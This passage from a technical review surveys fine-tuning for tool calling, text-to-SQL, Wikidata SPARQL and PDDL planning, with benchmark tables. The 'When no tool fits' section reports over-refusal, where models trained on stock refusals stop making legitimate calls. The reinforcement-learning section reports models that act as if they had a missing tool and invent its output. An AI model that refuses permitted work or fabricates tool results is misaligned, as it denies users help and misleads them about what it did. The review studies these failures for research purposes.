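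A second experiment varied how much the test tasks differed from the training tasks. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office with a calendar, mailbox and task list, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on tasks whose outcomes a program had verified. Success rose from 53% to 99% on new tasks of the same kinds, from 52% to 81% on unfamiliar kinds of tasks with distracting tools also listed in the prompt, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools never appeared in training.

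The training taught the model to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions, such as sending an email, but this habit did not carry over well to the shop. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the model had tied the habit to the names of particular tools and lost much of it with unfamiliar ones. Adding a label to each tool description that said whether the action was irreversible helped only a little. They also cite Hammer, an earlier function-calling model whose developers masked function names during training because models were overfitting to the naming style of their data. Masking makes the model rely on a function's description, which is more useful than its name when the model has never seen the function.

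### When no tool fits

*When2Call*, a 2025 dataset, creates examples of declining by turning successful calls into unanswerable requests. It either removes a necessary detail, so that the right response is a question, or changes the request so that none of the tools can satisfy it. According to *Every Sample Counts* (2026), the training set has 4,500 calls, 3,000 follow-up questions and 3,000 statements that the model cannot help. For preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, *When2Call* adds an equal number of pairs in which a correct call is the better answer, to keep the model from losing its ability to make calls.

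Kovalenko and Redchych found that stock refusals in widely used public datasets cut a small model's accuracy on Berkeley's non-live questions from 88.0% to 31.4%, because the model stopped making calls. The model still scored almost perfectly on the researchers' own tasks, so they would have missed the problem without an outside test. Filtering out the refusals restored accuracy to 84.8% but made the model worse at declining. A stock refusal uses nearly the same words every time, so a model can probably learn it as quickly as it learns a format, without learning when it applies.

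Adding "near misses", in which the prompt offers a related tool that can't do the job, worked better. A model trained with these matched the untuned model at declining and slightly exceeded its Berkeley average (70.0 against 68.7). However, the examples had to show the right reason for declining. Learning to decline when a necessary tool was missing did not teach the model to decline off-topic requests.

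A model can also score well on declining calls because it has lost the ability to make any. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to write proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The study then added examples of using tools to work on such proofs.

| Model | Simple Python calls | No suitable function |
|---|---|---|
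| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 80.0% |
| After training on proofs | 10.8% | 95.8% |
| With 100 tool-use examples added | 93.5% | 21.7% |
| With about 120,000 added | 83.8% | 67.1% |

A hundred examples were enough to restore function calling, but the model then made calls in almost four out of five cases where it should have made none. More examples partly corrected this but made ordinary calls somewhat less accurate. Measuring only the accuracy of ordinary calls, or only how often the model correctly makes no call, would therefore be misleading.

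Other results are mixed. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) trained small models and tested them on conversations in which a necessary function is missing at first. Success rose from 0% to 15.6% for a Gemma 4 model and from 11.7% to 31.7% for Qwen3-4B, although Qwen did worse on long conversations and on requests with missing details. *TOUMAII* (2026) used preference training on a 3-billion-parameter Granite model. Training on 50,000 examples from the study's own dataset lowered the model's Berkeley irrelevance score from 76% to between 66% and 69%, depending on the sample. With another dataset, the score stayed between 75% and 78%.

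Models also call tools for questions they could answer directly. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples whose target was a direct answer if the model had succeeded without a tool, and a tool call if it hadn't. The model averaged 0.94 calls per task before training, 1.00 after full fine-tuning, and 0.94 after LoRA. A separate small classifier that helped decide when to call a tool cut the average to 0.58 and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

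### Tool hallucination after reinforcement learning

Many developers follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured how RL affects whether a model declines to call a tool when none is suitable. They wrote requests that only a set of 296 tools could satisfy. In one test the prompt offered no tools, and in the other it offered one irrelevant tool. A language model judged whether the response used an unsuitable tool or made one up.

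They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on tool-use tasks, with and without a requirement to reason before each call.

| Version | Hallucinated, no tool offered | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool offered | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL, direct calls | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL, reasoning before calls | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The reasoning version also improved on a set of Berkeley's multi-turn tasks, from 13.6% to 23.5%, so a leaderboard that tested only successful calls would not have revealed the problem. In the test without tools, the requests often named the missing tool ("Please use the get_restaurant_address tool"). In these cases the model responded as if it had the tool and made up the output, but it did not invent the tool's name.

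Yin and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to reasoning. But their table shows that the reasoning version also learned the tool tasks much more thoroughly, which could explain the increase too, since a model with more practice at successful calls may be more likely to make calls. Hallucination also rose when they used RL on school maths problems that involved no tools, which supports their view.

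The other comparisons are weaker. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces hallucinated in 74.3% of cases when no tool was available, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary version, but DeepSeek had started from a different Qwen model specialised in maths. For the newer Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning on raised the rate only from 4.1% to 5.4% when no tool was available, but from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool.

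Telling the RL-trained model not to use tools it didn't have lowered the first rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Preference training that favored honest refusals and correct calls lowered it to 55.8%, but also reduced the reward on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

RL can have a smaller effect when the training includes requests that the model should not simply carry out. *GenesisFunc* contains such cases, and its developers also tried RL with reasoning turned on. On ACEBench's special cases, which test how a model handles incomplete or faulty requests, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.7%. RL alone gave 82.5%, and supervised fine-tuning followed by RL on only multi-turn conversations gave 82.9%. The benchmarks differ, so these results don't refute Yin and colleagues, but they suggest that the mix of tasks matters as much as the training method. In the same tests, a model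 fine-tuned on ToolACE did well on ordinary requests but scored 1% on the special cases.

### Small fine-tuned models and large prompted ones in 2026

On single-turn calls, small fine-tuned models can match or beat large prompted ones. *GenesisFunc*'s 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.3% on Berkeley's non-live questions, compared with 89.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.9% for GPT-4o. Training on tools from the benchmark gave it an advantage, and an untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 91.2%. On ACEBench's ordinary requests, GPT-4o scored 82.6% and *GenesisFunc*'s model scored 73.6%.

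The 2026 papers include only partial comparisons with newer models on version 4 of the leaderboard. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested prompted models on a sample of 309 questions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.5% when it wrote calls in JSON and 86.1% when it wrote a program that made the calls. Good small models score at least as high on the single-turn categories, but the sample may contain a different mix of questions, and stronger models have come out since.

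Single-turn scores are a poor predictor of performance on longer tasks. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score near the maximum on non-live questions and still fail multi-turn ones. The untuned Granite model in *TOUMAII* scored 87.0% on non-live calls but 23.0% on multi-turn tasks. Fine-tuning has brought small gains on multi-turn tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych's office training raised Qwen3-4B from 21.9% to 26.6%, while the untuned Qwen3-32B in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* averaged 46.4%. Model size therefore seems to help more than this kind of training.

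The multi-turn test also penalises caution. After each turn, it compares the state of a simulated service with the state the reference calls produce. The simulated user never answers questions, so a model that asks before deleting a file fails the turn. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych report that the reference solution deletes, sends, buys or does something similar without asking in 322 of the 734 turns in the basic category. One of their models lost about 1.5 points because they had trained it to confirm such actions. The score would therefore mislead a help desk that wants a model to ask for confirmation before closing a batch of incidents.

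*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) compares both kinds of model on conversations that mix several kinds of task, including some that require the model to ask for clarification.

| Model | Single-call tasks | Tasks needing clarification | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking (prompted) | 56.6% | 52.3% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (prompted) | 60.2% | 41.8% | 12.5% |
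| ToolACE2-8B (fine-tuned) | 62.1% | 34.0% | 7.4% |
| xLAM-2-8B (fine-tuned) | 62.1% | 24.2% | 5.1% |

The fine-tuned models were slightly better at single calls but much worse at recognising when they needed more information, and they completed about half as many whole conversations. All four models are now old, and even the best failed in more than 85% of conversations.

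## Querying databases and knowledge graphs

A prompt for function calling can usually describe every available function. Text-to-SQL systems do much the same with a database's tables and columns, so the model can copy the names it needs. With this schema in its prompt, a fine-tuned model can write correct SQL for databases it has never seen, although models that were already good at SQL gain little from the training. Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, is far too large to describe in a prompt because it has more than 100 million items, each with its own number. Models that have to recall these numbers do badly even after fine-tuning on more than 20,000 checked pairs of questions and queries, and they fail almost completely on items missing from those pairs.

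### Readable names and arbitrary numbers

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. In Wikidata, identifiers for entities start with Q and those for relations start with P, so Albert Einstein is Q937 and "spouse" is P26. Queries in SPARQL, the standard language for such graphs, have to use these identifiers. Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, give the example of a user who asks which film Sergei Eisenstein edited. The query is:

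```sparql
select distinct ?sbj where {
  ?sbj wdt:p1040 wd:q8003 .
  ?sbj wdt:p31 wd:q11424 }
```

The first condition matches anything whose film editor (P1040) is Eisenstein (Q8003). The second keeps only instances of (P31) a film (Q11424). A model can't infer the number 8003 from the wording of the question. But in a SQL database of films, the column corresponding to P1040 might be called `editor`, which a model could guess even without a schema.

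A wrong identifier is also harder to notice in Wikidata. Wikidata numbers its items in sequence, so a made-up number often belongs to an unrelated person, place or protein. The query then runs and returns an empty or wrong answer. Because the identifier exists, this is strictly a meaning error rather than an invented name, and a program that only checks whether each identifier exists would not catch it.

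### Recalling identifiers after fine-tuning

Sharma and colleagues used LC-QuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions paired with SPARQL queries over Wikidata. Its ordinary split has about 21,000 training and 6,000 test questions. They also built a split with 24,000 training and 3,000 test questions in which every test query contains at least one identifier absent from the training set.

They fine-tuned T5-Small, an early model with 60 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. They also prompted GPT-4o with 25 worked examples. In the results below, the models had to supply every identifier from memory.

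| Model | Test identifiers | Queries with an invented identifier | Query match | All relations right | All entities right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, fine-tuned | Ordinary split | 30.0% | 37.8% | 89.7% | 42.9% |
| T5-Small, fine-tuned | Some unseen | 61.7% | 0.16% | 84.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Ordinary split | 89.8% | 0.75% | 61.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Some unseen | 91.0% | 0.03% | 65.4% | 0.5% |
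| GPT-4o, 25 examples | Ordinary split | 81.0% | 2.8% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o, 25 examples | Some unseen | 85.9% | 1.5% | 48.9% | 4.1% |

*Query match* is the share of outputs identical to the reference query after a program standardises variable names and ignores the order of conditions. An identifier counts as invented if it does not occur in the dataset, even if it exists in Wikidata. The first column of percentages therefore overstates how many identifiers are actually invented, especially for models that learned about Wikidata in their general training.

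T5-Small's score fell from 37.8% to 0.16%, or about five queries out of 3,000, largely because of how the split works. A model that knows only the identifiers in its training pairs cannot write a query that needs a different one. T5-Small's separate scores for relations and entities are more informative. Questions about many different people and places use the same relations, such as "instance of", so their identifiers appear many times in the training pairs. T5-Small still got all the relations right in 84.8% of queries on the harder split. Most entities appear far less often, and even on the ordinary split it got them all right in fewer than half of the queries.

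The model also often wrote an identifier that was in the dataset but wrong. On the ordinary split, 57.1% of T5-Small's queries had the wrong set of entities but only 30.0% contained an invented identifier, so at least 27% had the wrong entities with no invented identifiers.

Llama is more than 100 times larger than T5-Small but recalled far fewer entities. One likely reason is that its training involved less repetition. Sharma and colleagues updated all of T5-Small's weights over 150 passes through the data, but trained Llama with LoRA for 10 passes. Because the identifier numbers follow no pattern, a model can learn them only through repetition. Llama did learn to write queries, since a version trained with candidate identifiers in the prompt reached a query match of 81.4%.

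Fine-tuned Llama also did worse than prompted GPT-4o on entities, but better on relations. GPT-4o may have learned the identifiers of some well-known entities in its general training. The study did not test Llama before fine-tuning, so it does not show whether fine-tuning raised or lowered Llama's rate of invented identifiers.

### Looking up identifiers after writing the query

Sharma and colleagues' solution is to have the model write a description wherever an identifier belongs. A program then looks up the identifiers. For the Eisenstein question, the model's output would look roughly like this:

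```text
select distinct ?sbj where {
  ?sbj relation1 entity1 .
  ?sbj relation2 entity2 }

relation1 = film editor: person who edited the film
entity1   = Sergei Eisenstein: Soviet film director
relation2 = instance of: class to which this item belongs
entity2   = film: work made of moving images
```

The lookup program keeps one index of entities and one of relations. It first searches for an exact match to the short label, such as "film editor". If it finds none or several, it converts the label and description into a vector and picks the entry with the most similar vector. To make training pairs, the researchers replaced the identifiers in existing queries with labels and descriptions from Wikidata.

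They compared this method with ordinary retrieval, in which the question itself serves as the search query.

| Model | Test identifiers | Invented, list in prompt | Query match, list in prompt | Invented, placeholders | Query match, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | Ordinary split | 14.7% | 67.0% | 0.0% | 86.4% |
| T5-Small | Some unseen | 16.0% | 64.1% | 0.0% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary split | 7.2% | 81.4% | 0.0% | 87.8% |
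| Llama 3.1 8B | Some unseen | 7.7% | 81.2% | 0.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary split | 4.9% | 27.2% | 0.01% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o | Some unseen | 3.5% | 23.7% | 0.0% | 58.4% |

The rates of invented identifiers are near zero because the program can only return entries from its index. More importantly, it usually returned the right ones. T5-Small's queries had all the right entities 93.2% of the time on the ordinary split and 90.4% on the harder one. Most of the remaining errors are therefore errors of meaning, such as choosing the wrong one of two people with the same name.

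Both methods almost eliminated the gap between familiar and unseen identifiers for the fine-tuned models, as retrieved lists of names did for steps in ServiceNow's workflows. Placeholders probably did better than lists because a question often does not resemble the entries needed to answer it. The Eisenstein question never mentions "instance of", so a search based on its wording could easily miss that relation. A model that has drafted the query can search for the relation directly, in the same format as the index.

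With placeholders, the tiny T5-Small beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on LC-QuAD. Some of this lead comes from learning the dataset's conventions, since query match favors queries written the same way as the reference. But T5-Small also led when the returned answers were compared, scoring 86.8 out of 100 to GPT-4o's 62.2 on the ordinary split.

The order reversed on QALD-10, a harder set with only 412 training questions. GPT-4o scored 51.2 for its answers, Llama 39.4 and T5-Small 22.1, although the researchers had first trained the two smaller models on LC-QuAD. None of the three invented an identifier, but their query match was at most 29.2%, so most of the errors must have come from the structure of the query or the choice of identifiers. All three also picked the right entities less often with placeholders than with a list in the prompt (65.5% against 74.6% for GPT-4o). Sharma and colleagues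 suggest combining the two methods but did not test this.

The lookup step also lets the system refuse without training on refusals. The researchers removed some entities from the index to make certain questions unanswerable, and had the system refuse whenever its best match was not similar enough. A stricter similarity threshold led to more correct refusals but fewer correct answers to the other questions. A threshold of about 0.85 gave the best balance.

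The main uncertainty is whether these results would hold with a much larger index. The tested index contained only the identifiers used in the dataset, including those in the test questions. Adding irrelevant entities until the index was nine times larger lowered Llama's query match by about 4%. That is encouraging, but even the larger index covered only a small part of Wikidata, where many more entries share similar names.

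### Testing whether models remember a benchmark

Another problem with public Wikidata benchmarks is that their questions and queries may have been in a model's general training data. Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* by giving 11 open models, with 7 to 123 billion parameters, three versions of the same prompt.

For the question "Who developed Skype?", the first version is a request for a Wikidata query with no further information. The second includes the right identifiers, Q40984 for Skype and P178 for "developer". The third replaces them with random numbers (`kg:6211` and `kg:1548`) and does not mention Wikidata, so the model has the same information but no familiar identifiers. A program restores the real identifiers before running the query.

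The table gives the share of correct answers on QALD-9-plus, a new edition of a widely used benchmark.

| Model | No identifiers given | Real identifiers given | Masked identifiers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 24% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1% | 56% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 40% | 35% |
| Mistral-Large (123B) | 6% | 61% | 46% |

Even the best of these models could rarely produce a correct query from memory. Masking the identifiers lowered every model's accuracy, although the prompt still contained everything the query needed. The smallest model had the largest relative loss, producing only a third as many correct queries. Some models also wrote real Wikidata identifiers when those in the prompt were masked. For example, one used Wikidata's identifier for mass in a query about the moons of Jupiter. All 11 models made this mistake more often on QALD-9-plus than on MCWQ,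 a rarely used benchmark.

On MCWQ, the best model answered 15% of 155 questions correctly with the real identifiers, and no model got more than two right with masked ones. Gashkov and colleagues conclude that memorisation accounts for much of the success on the popular benchmark. They rewrote 140 of the MCWQ questions in more natural English to check whether clumsy wording had caused the low scores, but the scores hardly changed.

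The masking test is good evidence that familiar identifiers help. The comparison between benchmarks is weaker evidence, because MCWQ questions often combine more conditions and may be harder. Recalled identifiers can't explain most of the success with masked prompts, since the same models answered at most 6% of questions when they had to recall the identifiers. The models may have remembered the structure of some queries, or been able to write simple SPARQL from the information given. In either case, a company with a private knowledge graph should expect lower scores than the public benchmarks suggest.

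### Fine-tuning for databases outside the training set

Text-to-SQL researchers usually test models on databases that were not in the training data and put the new schema in the prompt. Each test database is therefore a new domain, though the query language and often the style of question stay the same. The two main benchmarks are Spider, with 200 databases, and BIRD, whose 95 databases are larger and messier.

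Two studies compare prompting with fine-tuning on the same models. *Optimizing Small Language Models for NL2SQL via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (Solanki, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used 600 Spider questions, chosen to include few easy ones. *Integrating Reasoning and Generalization in Text-to-SQL via Self-Enhanced Fine-Tuning* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used both benchmarks. The figures are execution accuracy.

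| Model and test | Prompted | Fine-tuned on queries | Fine-tuned with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Spider questions | 73.2% | 72.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Spider questions | 73.0% | 73.8% | – |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, Spider questions | 36.2% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spider | 56.0% | 71.0% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIRD | 41.2% | 41.9% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Spider | 75.3% | 73.5% | 77.8% |
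| Qwen 2.5 7B, BIRD | 45.4% | 42.2% | 53.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning helped the models that started with low scores on Spider but did little for the others, and it made Qwen 2.5 7B slightly worse on both benchmarks. Solanki and colleagues suspect that training on bare queries makes a strong model match patterns instead of reasoning. Their evidence is thin, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop from 62.5% to 57.5% on the 40 most complex questions is a difference of only two questions.

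The last column covers models that learned to write out their reasoning before the query. For Qwen-7B-Chat, an old model, each training example explained which tables, columns and joins the query needed. Lyu and colleagues had their model generate its own explanations and kept those that led to the right result. Their full system also retrieves similar examples and uses error messages to repair queries, so training accounts for only part of its gain. Leaving out the fine-tuning lowered Llama's accuracy by 4.3 points on Spider but only 1.3 on BIRD, while leaving out the repair step lowered it by 1.6 points on Spider and 5.7 on BIRD.

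Solanki and colleagues also counted the queries that failed to run. Before training, Qwen-7B-Chat wrote 217 correct queries, 223 that failed to run and, by subtraction, 160 that ran but returned the wrong result. After training with reasoning, the numbers were 327, 106 and 167. Training roughly halved the number of queries that failed to run, but users would still receive about as many wrong results with no error message. Some queries may have moved from failing to wrong, and others from wrong to correct.

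Other comparisons also suggest that SQL training matters most for small models. *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings with Small LLMs via Iterative Retry Workflows* (2026) reports average accuracy above 55% for SQL-specialised models with about 1 billion parameters, compared with about 18% for chat models of that size. In *LLMSQL* (2025), several models with 1 to 4 billion parameters passed 90% after fine-tuning on simple questions about single tables, while the larger gpt-oss-20B scored about 78%. The benefit can also carry over to another benchmark. In *SLM-SQL* (2025), small models trained on BIRD gained about 24 points on average on Spider, although their training included reinforcement learning and the system sampled 16 queries per question.

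### Teaching a model to reject near misses

The ordinary training loss also penalises tokens that would begin an equally good query. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SQLoom*, add a loss that compares correct options with similar wrong ones. If a question asks for students with "at least two" courses, for example, `>= 2` is correct and `> 2` is a near miss. For each such choice, the added loss is

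ℓ = −log [ Σ s(correct options) / Σ s(all options) ],

where s is a positive score that rises as the model makes an option's distinctive tokens more probable than an earlier version of the model did. The loss is small when the correct options hold nearly all of the total score. It does not matter how they divide that score among themselves, so one valid wording does not have to push out another.

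A parser identifies tokens that would break the grammar or refer to a missing table or column. For subtler mistakes, GPT-4 proposes wrong queries and a program runs each one alongside a correct query. Since a wrong query can return the right result by luck, the program generates small test databases until it finds one on which the two queries return different results.

This training raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on Spider's development set from 62.9% with a plain prompt to 88.7%. The trained model scored 89.2% on Spider's test set and 73.4% on BIRD's development set. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data led to scores 8.8 points lower on the Spider test set and 10.3 points lower on BIRD. With the same plain prompt, the best model without further training, Qwen3-235B, scored about 75% on Spider's development set.

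However, the final version also received up to three verified example queries from the same database, which a newly installed database would not have. These examples added 0.7 to 2.1 points on Spider, depending on question difficulty, so most of the gain remains without them.

A plain prompt is also a weak baseline. In *ZAS-SQL* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 86.2% on Spider's development set and 86.3% on the test set without fine-tuning, using a prompt that included rules drawn from earlier failures. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, several systems that call GPT-4 repeatedly scored between 85% and 87%. So the fine-tuned model leads good prompting on Spider by only a few points. Its speed may matter more in practice, since it took 0.42 seconds per query and was 23 times faster than one of the GPT-4 systems.

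### When the new schema is very different or very large

Fine-tuning on examples from other databases may not help a model query a difficult new one. *SQL-Exchange* (2025) found that it helped little on two hard BIRD databases and sometimes did harm. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 6.7% to 5.6% after fine-tuning on examples from other databases, but rose to 14.6% with examples written for the new schema. These percentages would fit a test of 89 questions, which would make the fall one question and the rise seven.

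To write these pairs, a language model replaces the names and values in an existing query but keeps its structure. For example, a query that joins two tables to find a city's "bad aliases" becomes one that finds the types of bond in a given molecule. Between 68% and 94% of the converted queries ran, depending on the model and benchmark. A second model rated 55% to 90% as matching their new questions, so the pairs need further checks before training.

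Company databases can also have schemas too large to fit in a prompt. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists unfamiliar schemas among the main obstacles and cites 81.67% as the best published result on BIRD's test set. Spider 2.0 uses business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. In the original study's best-known result, a system built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.0% of the Spider 2.0 tasks, compared with 91.2% on the first Spider. That model dates from 2024 and newer ones do much better on many tasks, but fitting such a schema into a prompt is still a problem. Systems have to select part of the schema first, and the model then has to guess the name of any column they miss.

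### Errors that remain when the names are in the prompt

Models given the schema still make mistakes with names, mostly column names. When *SQL-Exchange* converted queries to new schemas, more than 90% of the database errors concerned column references. Typical causes were columns assigned to the wrong table, nonexistent columns, and missing quotation marks around names containing spaces. Wrong table names caused at most 3.2% of the database errors. A schema has many more columns than tables, and to copy a column correctly, the model must also keep track of which table it belongs to.

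Fine-tuning leaves a similar weakness. Fu and colleagues classified 211 errors that Qwen3-1.7B made on Spider after ordinary fine-tuning. Wrong columns were the most common error on all but the easiest questions, followed by misread questions and wrong calculations. Most of these queries were valid SQL, so checking names against the catalogue would not have found their mistakes.

Moore and colleagues examined when such errors appear as queries become more complex. They took 500 BIRD questions and broke each reference query into simpler runnable queries, which gave 1,384 steps. In a help-desk database, the steps might list incidents, keep only the open ones, and then count them for each technician. GPT-4o-mini wrote a question for every step, and five prompted models answered them. The models were old, and the best, GPT-4.1-mini, got 42.8% of the final queries right.

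The most common problems were conflicts with the schema and unnecessary clauses. If a model's query conflicted with the schema at an early step, its final query often did too. Unnecessary clauses were more likely than other errors to first appear in the final query. Giving the models their earlier questions and answers made most kinds of new error less common but repeated errors more common. Average accuracy barely changed, at 38.3% without this history and 37.6% with it.

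These categories are rough. The rule for schema conflicts also flags some punctuation and wildcards, and the rule for unnecessary clauses flags any clause missing from the reference, even a harmless one. The study included no fine-tuned models. It suggests that developers should check names at each step of a conversation before the model builds on them, but Moore and colleagues did not test this.

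### Training one schema into the weights

A company that uses a single database could train a model to recall the schema, so that the prompt doesn't have to include it. Soni, Chourasia and colleagues (2026), in *Schema on the Inside*, did this for an app that answers questions about cricket statistics. For every question, their earlier system sent Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash a prompt of about 17,000 tokens containing the schema, background on cricket and instructions for avoiding common errors. The new system uses Qwen3-8B and a prompt of fewer than 100 tokens, made up of the question and a label for the database, `cricket_stats_db_v1`.

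The training had two phases. The first used 80,000 questions with the full prompt and 15,000 examples in which the model had to write out the schema from its label. The second used 150,000 questions with only the short prompt, so the model had to recall the names. A larger model, QwQ 32B, produced the queries, and the team kept those that ran, so the training set may still contain queries that run but don't match the meaning of the question.

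On 30,000 unseen questions from users, the results were:

| System | Queries that ran | Correct, of those that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 17,000-token prompt | 95.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, full two-phase training | 98.4% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, without writing out the schema | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, short prompts only | 75.0% | – |

Multiplying the two columns shows that the fine-tuned model answered about 91% of all questions correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 85%. These figures are approximate because a language model judged which answers were correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model now.

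The last two rows show how much recall depends on the training design. With short prompts alone, the model saw names only in the queries that used them, and a quarter of its queries failed to run. Repeating the whole schema thousands of times trains the model on rare columns as often as common ones. The pairs then teach it which names belong with which requests. Memorizing this schema is much easier than memorizing Wikidata, because the names have meanings and the schema fits into a prompt.

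All the test questions concerned the database used in training, so the results show how the model handles new requests but not new schema names. Soni and colleagues say that a fixed schema is essential to the approach and that significant changes would require further fine-tuning. If a developer renames a column, a prompted system needs only a one-line edit to the prompt, whereas the fine-tuned model would keep writing the old name until the team had generated new training pairs and retrained it. The original training ran on eight H100 graphics processors.

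Until then, a renamed or deleted column would at least cause a visible error. But if the company kept a column's name and changed its meaning, for example from runs in a match to runs in a season, the old queries would still execute and return wrong figures. A note in the prompt about the change might help, but the second phase of training contained no such notes, so the model would not have practiced letting them override what it remembers.

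The approach is therefore worthwhile only if enough questions arrive between schema changes. It saves about 17 billion prompt tokens per million questions, which can pay for retraining in a popular app with a stable database. A help desk that adds tables every month would probably do better with the schema in the prompt.

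## Writing plans in a formal planning language

In a planning problem, the prompt contains every name and rule needed for a correct answer, and a program can check whether the answer both runs and achieves the goal. Planning is therefore a good test of whether fine-tuning on checked pairs teaches a skill that transfers to new domains. In the main experiment, a small fine-tuned model wrote valid plans for most new problems in the domains it was trained on, but for none in two other domains.

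### Planning problems and how VAL checks a plan

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a problem in two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the facts that can hold and the available actions. The problem file lists the particular objects, the facts that are true at the start and the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, give the example of a truck that has to deliver a package from Paris to London. Its `drive` action could look like this:

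```lisp
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The preconditions must hold before the action, so the truck has to be in the first city and a road has to lead to the second. The effects are the facts that change. If the domain also has actions for loading and unloading, a correct plan is:

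```lisp
(load package1 truck1 paris)
(drive truck1 paris london)
(unload package1 truck1 london)
```

The standard verifier for such plans is a program called VAL. It starts from the initial facts and goes through the actions in order, checking each action's preconditions and then applying its effects. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds. (*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a custom checker that works in much the same way.)

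| Faulty plan | Why VAL rejects it | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| `(drive truck1 paris` | The parenthesis never closes | Form error |
| `(fly truck1 paris london)` | The domain has no `fly` action | Invented name |
| Unload in London before driving there | The truck is still in Paris, so a precondition fails | Meaning error |
| Drive to London, back to Paris, and so on | Every action is allowed, but the package never arrives | Meaning error |

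VAL doesn't need a reference answer, and it accepts any plan that works, even one longer than necessary. However, it can't check whether the problem file describes what the user wanted.

### High scores on familiar domains, zero on new ones

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, built their training set by generating random problems, solving them with a conventional planner and checking every plan with VAL. This gave 40,000 examples, 4,000 from each of ten domains used in the 2023 International Planning Competition. They set aside a fifth for validation and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the rest. Each prompt contained the full domain and problem files, and the correct output was the plan.

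On 1,000 held-out problems from the same ten domains, 62.0% of the model's plans were valid after one pass through the data and 82.9% after three. The scores varied between domains, from 100% in Floor-tile and Spanner to 56% in Parking and 16% in Satellite. The model solved none of the 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two domains that were not in its training data (250 problems each).

The researchers don't report a score for the untuned model. But they mention that reinforcement learning starting from that model would have produced very few rewards, so the model probably wrote few valid plans in any domain.

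### Renaming the symbols and shortening the notation

Belcamino and colleagues trained three variants to find out what the model had learned. In the first, they replaced the names of all actions, facts, types and objects with arbitrary symbols, so that `drive` might become `a_0`. The new names were consistent within an example but changed from one example to the next. Training started with mostly original names and gradually moved to fully renamed problems. They also renamed the test problems.

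Another variant used a more compact notation for the plans. The standard format numbers each step, puts it in parentheses and ends the plan with a marker. The compact version keeps only the actions and their arguments, as in `move truck1 depot1 depot2`, and a program restores the rest before VAL checks the plan.

The last variant added reinforcement learning with rewards based on VAL's verdict. These are the percentages of valid plans:

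| Domain | Standard training | Renamed symbols | Compact notation | Reward from VAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Average of all ten familiar domains | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Rover and Briefcase (new) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Belcamino and colleagues conclude that the model depended heavily on the surface form of its input and output. That conclusion may be too broad, because most of each drop in the average score comes from one domain. Renaming the symbols lowers the average only from 81.2% to 79.3% when Maintenance is excluded, and the compact notation lowers it only from 82.1% to 79.8% when Blocksworld is excluded.

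The cause of the collapse in those two domains is unclear. Renaming removed the meaning of the words and also prevented the model from learning what a particular name does across many examples. The experiment can't separate these effects. The Blocksworld result may also reflect unstable training. Even with the standard notation, the model's score in that domain went from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over the three passes, and the researchers trained each variant only once.

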